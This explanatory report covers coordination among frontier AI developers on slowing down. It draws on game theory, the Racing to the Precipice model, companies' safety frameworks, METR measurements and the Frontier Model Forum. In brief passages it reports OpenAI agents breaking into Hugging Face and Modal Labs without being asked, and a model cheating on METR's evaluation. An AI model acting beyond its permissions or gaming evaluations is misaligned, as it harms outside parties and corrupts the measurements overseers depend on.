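# Coordination among AI developers on safety, and the evidence for government intervention

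## Why are AI developers talking about slowing down together?

Coordination among AI developers on safety means that two or more companies act together, or that each acts on condition that the others do the same. Examples include warning a rival about a newly found danger and agreeing with other companies to slow down. The companies involved, called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached.

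The idea of a joint slowdown first drew wide attention in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. The leading developers did not pause. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense at the time because nobody could have said what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones.

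Although Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, his September 2026 essay calls for slowing down. It gives two reasons. AI has advanced drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI now helps to build AI. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. Amodei proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

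### The companies and what they compete for

In early 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and OpenAI (ChatGPT) (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). Other developers are close enough in capability to matter, and METR has also measured public models from Elon Musk's xAI and from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

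AI companies compete most visibly for customers. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put the growth in the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the companies' ranking by revenue can change within months. Revenue pays for computing power (specialised chips and the data centers and electricity to run them), which determines how many experiments a company can run and how large a model it can train.

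Investors supply the rest of the money. In June 2026, Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and was racing OpenAI to go public, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026). The companies also recruit from the same small pool of researchers who have trained very large models, and those researchers now use a lot of computing power themselves. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for the coding agents that top researchers use.

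Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous body of data, usually over weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Much of the training that follows is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. Staff then test the model. Some tests measure usefulness, while a dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether the model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a biological weapon. Most frontier developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

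After training a model, AI developers often use it in their own work well before they release it to the public. "Slowing down" can therefore mean starting the next training run later, or holding back internal use or release. A company that delays only the release can keep using the unreleased model to build its successor.

### How fast is progress?

The best-known measure is METR's task-completion time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, several times each, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is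 the "50% time horizon". METR also uses the curve to find an 80% horizon, which is much shorter.

METR (2026) reported that its estimate of the horizon's doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026. By October the estimate was about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 61 hours. Its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes.

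A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases the comparison on someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, working on tidy, self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. The result therefore doesn't mean that a model can do 12 hours of any professional's job. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR treats anything above that length as unreliable. METR could give no firm figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success.

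The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human timings changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's measurements of work inside their own companies, and found that the extrapolated task lengths at 80% reliability were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found the gap widening, since OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. These findings are a serious objection to using the trend to forecast what AI can do in an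 office or a laboratory, or how fast its performance there will improve.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, 2026, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but judgment lagged behind coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

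### AI that helps to build AI

Judgment matters so much here because of recursive self-improvement, a repeating cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good described the possibility in 1965, as *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, which researches the effects of AI for Anthropic, published the company's internal data on how far the process had gone.

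Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. People still chose what to build and reviewed much of the code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. That figure measures the volume of code, and Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

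It is hard to say how large the overstatement is. Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in a personal capacity, tried to work out the real speed-up behind the eightfold figure, and readers of his post discussed a limiting case. Suppose half of an engineer's time was spent on work other than coding, and every piece of code needs its share of that work. Then even instantaneous coding could at most double the output of code. An eightfold rise would then have to mean either that AI has taken over much of the other work too, or that engineers now produce code they once would not have thought worth writing. Anthropic gives an example of the latter. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

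Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

The essay's experiments come closer to research itself. In a test of making the code that trains a small model run faster, Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But the goal and the scoring were fixed in advance, and the result is weak evidence of how much faster a real training run could go. To test how well models choose a direction, Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models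 what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a good move, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% for the best model in November 2025 to 64% is therefore evidence that models are improving, but it isn't evidence that they have better research judgment than people.

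OpenAI gives a similar account. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Udinmwen reports that, in figures OpenAI published in November, the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models).

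All of this describes work going into models. To see whether the models themselves were improving faster, METR placed staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on interviews and internal data, and its central measure was an index combining scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. With models from all developers included, the index had risen at 1.4 times its earlier rate. Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

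Even so, the assessment is the strongest public evidence for Amodei's claim about speed, since it comes from outsiders and concerns results. But it covers only benchmark performance on well-specified tasks at one company. The case for pacing depends on whether capabilities are growing faster than the safety work meant to contain them, and these figures measure only capabilities. The same tools may also speed up safety work. In one Anthropic experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, Claude agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with 23% for two human researchers, though the method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

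Growth may also level off. Anthropic concedes in the June essay that its exponential curves may turn out to be S-curves, which climb steeply and then flatten. This could happen if research judgment does not come from more data and computing power, or if chips and electricity run short. The company thinks this is unlikely because it has not yet seen any of its curves bend. But, as METR points out, the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so the data so far cannot show where a ceiling lies.

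### One delay in three forms

An AI developer could decide on its own to hold back a new model until it passes a safety test, such as one that checks whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The company would write the test into its safety framework, and its own managers would decide whether the model had passed. The delay could start at once because nobody else would have to agree to it, but the same managers could end it when a rival pulled ahead. Anthropic thinks a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

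Several companies could instead agree that none of them will release such a model until it passes the same test. They could go further with a coordinated pause, in which they all stop specified work when the same trigger occurs and resume it under the same conditions. Anthropic said in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Each company would have to confirm that the others had stopped, and they would need to agree on who judges whether the trigger has occurred. Amodei adds that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

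A government could also require the delay by law, which would bind companies that would never sign an agreement. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that qualified third parties be required to test models above a set amount of computing power, and that the government be able to block the release of any that pose unacceptable risks. The proposal follows the example of aviation, where an aircraft must pass inspection before it carries passengers. Amodei acknowledges that officials may know too little to choose the right test. OpenAI also prefers to leave the matter to public authority. It argued that decisions about the pace of AI should not rest with "any one lab, company, or special interest group", in a report quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*.

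In practice, developers mix these forms. In September, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to its systems and staff. At the same time, it asked governments to require this of its competitors.

### Chronology

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. In 2025 California passed SB 53, a law requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) mentions a post on recursive self-improvement that OpenAI published in December 2025. METR issued its first Frontier Risk Report on May 19, 2026. On June 3 OpenAI published its report on who should decide the pace of AI, and on June 4 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. Amodei proposed mandatory testing later that month. In July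 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On September 6 OpenAI announced its automated research intern, and that month Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. METR released its assessment of Anthropic on November 5, OpenAI released new figures on its own research on November 18, and METR updated its time horizons on November 20. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

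## Why does competition make it hard for one developer to slow down?

A company that slows down alone bears all the losses from the delay. Its customers and researchers may leave for a rival. But if the delay makes AI safer, everyone benefits, including the rivals that kept going. This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to.

Some collective action problems are good for the public. In a price war, every company would earn more if none cut prices, but customers gain because they all do. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) contrasts this with a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because it expects its rivals to do so. This can harm people who never bought the product.

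Many people inside the industry think they are in such a race. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories say "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* likens the situation to the best-known collective action problem in game theory. Another game closely resembles the prisoner's dilemma but is easier to solve.

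### Two companies, two games

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. A's payoff comes first, and higher is better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, they end up with 1 each, although both could have had 3 if both had slowed.

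Now suppose the other payoffs stay the same, but a company that races while its rival slows gets only 2, perhaps because it would be liable for accidents or because its managers fear the system they would be rushing to build.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still does better to race if B races, but now does better to slow if B slows. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from slowing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so slowing is better when *p* is above one half.

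The two games need different remedies. In the stag hunt, A will slow if it is confident enough that B will too. A promise that A can check may be enough, since neither company gains by breaking it while the other keeps it. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would get more by racing even if it were certain that B would slow, so something has to change the payoffs. With the numbers in the first table, a fine of more than 1 for racing would make slowing the better choice whatever the other company did.

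Repetition can also change the incentives. Companies face this choice with every new model, so they can punish a rival that races by racing themselves from then on. Suppose each round has a probability *q* of being followed by another. A company that always slows, facing a rival that does the same, expects 3/(1 − *q*) in total. If it races, it gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round because its rival races too, for an expected total of 4 + *q*/(1 − *q*). Slowing is better when *q* is above one third. Askell and colleagues note that repetition can give a prisoner's dilemma the structure of a stag hunt. They also warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round, with no later chance to retaliate. Recursive self-improvement could have this effect if it turned a small lead into a permanent one, so the prospect that makes a slowdown seem urgent could also make it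 harder to sustain.

It is hard to tell from public statements which game the companies are in. In June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down if its rivals verifiably did. When Amodei called for pacing in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a blog post hostile to pacing. Companies in a stag hunt would talk like this, but so would companies that intended to race, because in both tables a company that races does better if its rival slows.

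### Racing to the Precipice

Real companies can choose how much safety to give up, and they are uncertain who will win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

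In a race between two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, where neither knows its own capability or the other's, each wins half the time and expects 0.5 if both choose complete safety. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and its AI works in 90% of those cases, so it expects about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, and the cuts continue until both reach a safety level of 0.5, where each expects 0.25. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team has a reason to move, because cutting further to 0.4 would give it 0.238 and going back up to 0.6 would give it 0.243. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team expects half of what it would have if both had stayed completely safe.

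In general, a team chooses its safety level, *s*, by weighing the gain from a small cut in safety, ε, against the loss. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so the gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut only adds a risk of ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety.

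Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know more. If each knows only its own capability, weak teams gamble and strong ones are more careful. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the second. Their formulas give these chances of disaster, where each later row changes one thing from the first:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
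|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity halved (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Capability counts for more (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, since a team that is unlikely to win has little to lose by taking more risk. But more teams can lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With enmity *e* = 0.5 and the importance of capability µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

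Surprisingly, the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety, and a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. Today's companies can see much of each other's capabilities in public benchmarks and released models, although they hide their newest ones. The result is a reason for outside evaluators to be careful about publishing how far ahead each company is, but it doesn't show that companies should become more secretive. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. Companies also need to know about each other's safeguards and training plans to agree on a slowdown. The model only covers information about capability, so it doesn't weaken the case for checking safeguards.

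These numbers depend on the assumptions that there is one race with one winner and that only the winner's safety matters. Real companies have sold competing AI models for years, and the one in second place still earns money. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may be worth little in AI, since late entrants can learn from the leader's research, and they present their analysis as a pessimistic case. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that precautions only slow a team down, but some safety work, such as making a model follow instructions reliably, improves the product as well. On the other hand, teams in the model know exactly how much risk they are taking, while real teams might underestimate it and cut safety further. The percentages are therefore not forecasts. The effects of enmity and of a close race seem more trustworthy, because they don't depend on the exact numbers.

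### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, ask what would make cooperation more likely. Let *a* be a company's payoff when both companies cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it alone defects and *d* when both defect. It should cooperate if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*,

where *p* is again the probability that the other will cooperate. Each letter gives one condition: high trust (*p*), a shared upside (high *a*), low exposure (high *b*), low advantage (low *c*) and a shared downside (low *d*). In the stag hunt above, A needed to think it at least 50% likely that B would slow. Raising *a* from 3 to 4 would bring that down to a third. So would raising *b* from 0 to 0.5, cutting *c* from 2 to 1 or cutting *d* from 1 to 0.5.

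Trust between today's companies is limited, which is why Anthropic insists on verification. OpenAI's Charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, provided that project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites the Charter as evidence that OpenAI takes the danger of a race seriously. But the terms are vague, and a rival can't count on help that depends on how OpenAI interprets them. Askell and colleagues concede that their model treats cooperation as a yes-or-no choice that the other side can see, whereas a real company may not know whether its rival has kept an agreement.

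Altman has said that pacing AI is "in everyone's interest", and that it may be necessary to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. If all the leading companies slowed equally, they would keep their places relative to each other. But they would earn some revenue later than planned, and some need that revenue to pay for data centers they have already ordered.

A company that slows down alone could quickly fall behind its competitors and, as a result, lose the money it needs for computing power. A delay of a few weeks sets a company back much less than an open-ended halt, so companies that don't trust each other could begin with short delays and extend them if others follow.

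A developer also gains a lot by racing while others slow down, especially when the leaders are close together. A company with the best model could use it to build the next one while its rivals stood still. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers have made it costly to sell unsafe drugs. These pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and many of the people it might harm are not buyers. No company could pay for the damage from a large enough accident, so the threat of being sued would not fully deter companies from risking one.

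The shared downside has changed most since 2019. Altman described the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, which reached Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face, as the first security breach that had felt visceral, and Axios reports that OpenAI paused its own model training afterwards. An incident like this gives companies a more concrete idea of what they might all lose by racing. It has less effect on a company that blames its rival's carelessness and thinks its own systems are safe. Askell and colleagues argue that if one company underestimates the risks, a more careful rival has less reason to expect cooperation and more to fear from being overtaken.

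### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

The safety frameworks of both OpenAI and Anthropic contain provisions that depend on what rivals do, as we would expect if the companies feel competitive pressure.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers the case where another developer releases a system with a dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that capability. It would first have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support this. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

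The conditions do limit a race to the bottom. If every developer had this clause and kept to it, none could be the first to relax its safeguards, because the clause applies only after another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. But one careless developer is enough to trigger the clause, and OpenAI could then relax its safeguards to just above that developer's level. The test of overall risk may not prevent this. Once a dangerous system is widely available, each additional one adds less risk, so each company can truthfully call its contribution small.

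In May 2026, OpenAI said it would continue to use and revise the existing framework. It said this in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European law. The new document also has a rule, with no exception for a rival's conduct, that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks are above acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce them sufficiently.

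Anthropic has changed its position more. It published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example, if a reckless developer was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The October 2024 version widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

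In the March 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training of any model at least as capable as one whose security requirements it had not yet met. In a footnote, it said that it might lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones and posed a serious risk to the world, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In that case, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund think that many readers took the pause commitment to be binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

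In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Yet Anthropic also says in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of what it expected its rivals to do, which is how a race to the bottom begins in the theory.

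Anthropic's argument doesn't follow from *Racing to the Precipice*. In the base case with five teams and no information, the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 75% if one team left. But the teams in that model are all alike, while Anthropic assumes that it is more careful than the companies that would replace it, or that its safety research makes their systems safer too. Either could be true, but Anthropic is making these judgments about itself.

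Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest in early December. It contains two commitments to delay, both concerning "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own precautions at least match theirs.

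Neither commitment covers a close rival with weak safeguards, the case where the pressure to race is greatest. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" a pause in that case. The gap may soon matter. One test for a highly capable model is that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR's November assessment put Anthropic's models close to that doubling.

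Williams and Freund describe another change in Anthropic's policy. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards and could relax them if others did not follow. Under the new one, it starts lower and adopts the stronger safeguards if others do, or if it has a clear lead. In a stag hunt, two companies that change only in response to each other will stay as they started, whether careful or lax. Anthropic has limited the effect of starting lower by keeping its existing safeguards whatever its rivals do. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost.

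There is still a good argument for the change. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would break. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding the risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

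Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic slowed down alone. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company delayed its next pretraining run and also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. It had been preparing a broader policy for some time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes an October roadmap in which the company said rules about dangerous releases might need to be paired with measures on the speed of research.

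In the first table above, no company would do this, but the table leaves out a lot, including what the people who run a company care about. To study the worst case, Askell and colleagues assume that companies want only profit, which they say they don't find plausible. The delay was also short. Anthropic's decision is good evidence that a leading company will accept a modest cost without a deal, but it provides little evidence about whether one would accept a large cost.

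### The race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a different reason why a company might act first, which is that its good safety practice leads rivals to match it. He accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom, but argues that this race to the top is a strong force and that people underestimate it because it works quietly.

The mechanism Amodei describes in most detail is hiring. He writes that many candidates joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

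The first table can include competition for researchers. Experienced researchers are scarce, so one company's gain is usually another's loss. Suppose that good researchers prefer the company that slows, and that this shifts an amount *g* from the payoff of a company that races to that of one that slows. The payoff from slowing alone then rises from 0 to *g*, and the payoff from racing alone falls from 4 to 4 − *g*. If *g* is greater than 1, slowing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

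Nobody has shown that the effect is that large. Amodei doesn't say how many candidates cited a safety practice, or name a practice that a rival adopted because of them. He also heads the company that his account makes look good. Pay also influences these researchers. Felstead cites a report that Meta hired one of them from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but doubts that candidates' stated reasons are a reliable signal. Candidates know that Anthropic wants people who share its values, so they may cite a safety practice to fit in, and the companies they turn down may get a false impression of how much it matters to recruits.

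The best public evidence for a race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted one since Anthropic published the first, and say the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The frameworks have changed what companies disclose, but Anthropic's example was not the only cause. OpenAI credits METR with first proposing such policies, and wrote its own newest framework to comply with the law.

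Adopting a framework is also easier for a company than pausing. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' better safeguards applies only where the cost is similar or lower, and does not oblige it to delay a model. Its decision to drop the pause commitment suggests that it did not expect other companies to follow its example, since it would then have had much less reason to fear pausing alone.

Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback, because a company has more influence over its rivals when it is in the lead, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that if even Anthropic's standards are inadequate, Anthropic is drawing others into a faster race without making them safe enough in return. Amodei answers that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes has, but says that at other times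 it has not.

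## What have rival developers already done together?

AI developers have worked together on safety since 2023. Most of this work has not restricted what each company builds or sells.

### Sharing information

A company loses very little by warning its rivals about a safety problem. If Google finds a prompt that gets Gemini to explain how to make a nerve agent, a similar prompt may well work on Claude, and Google loses no customers by telling Anthropic. Frontier developers share such warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year, and the Forum still had those six members when its executive director testified to Congress in June 2026 (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

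In March 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about the dangers of frontier AI. The companies' experts and lawyers had spent a year working out what it should cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Under the agreement, as described in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members can tell each other about weaknesses in their models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and ways of tampering with training data. They can also share signs that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model, and evidence that a model can do something dangerous, such as help make biological weapons or act autonomously.

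Telling rivals about a dangerous capability is more sensitive than telling them about a jailbreak, because it also reveals roughly how advanced the company's newest model is, which could intensify a close race. The agreement is voluntary, so a company can keep such a finding to itself.

In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all these kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had used some of it to write guidance on questions that both a legitimate researcher and an attacker might ask. The update didn't give the number of warnings or an example of a model that a company had changed because of one. The full agreement isn't public either, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces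 it.

The members have also used the Forum to protect their products. In adversarial distillation, a developer trains its own model on a rival model's answers, in breach of the rival's terms of service. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a marketing page that cites Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were sharing methods of detecting distillation by Chinese companies. Meserole says distillation is a safety problem because the copy gains the original's capabilities without its safeguards. But the companies would want to stop the copying even if it posed no safety risk, so their cooperation here is weak evidence that they would share information when doing so hurt them.

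A warning system also depends on companies noticing their own accidents. In July, Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in by OpenAI's models days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Until then, OpenAI couldn't have warned anyone, and Hugging Face is not a member of the Forum.

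The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May 2026 it published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, which argues that companies need clearer rules and protections before they will share more. Meserole asked Congress for guidance on what competitors may tell each other under antitrust and export control law. He also said the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations in almost three years. That is a small sum in this industry, where Meta reportedly gave a single researcher a pay package about twenty times as large.

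### Testing each other's models

Letting a rival test your model is risky, because the rival may find something embarrassing and publish it. In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released. Both published their results that August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies switched off some of the filters normally used with these models, since the filters would have interfered with the tests.

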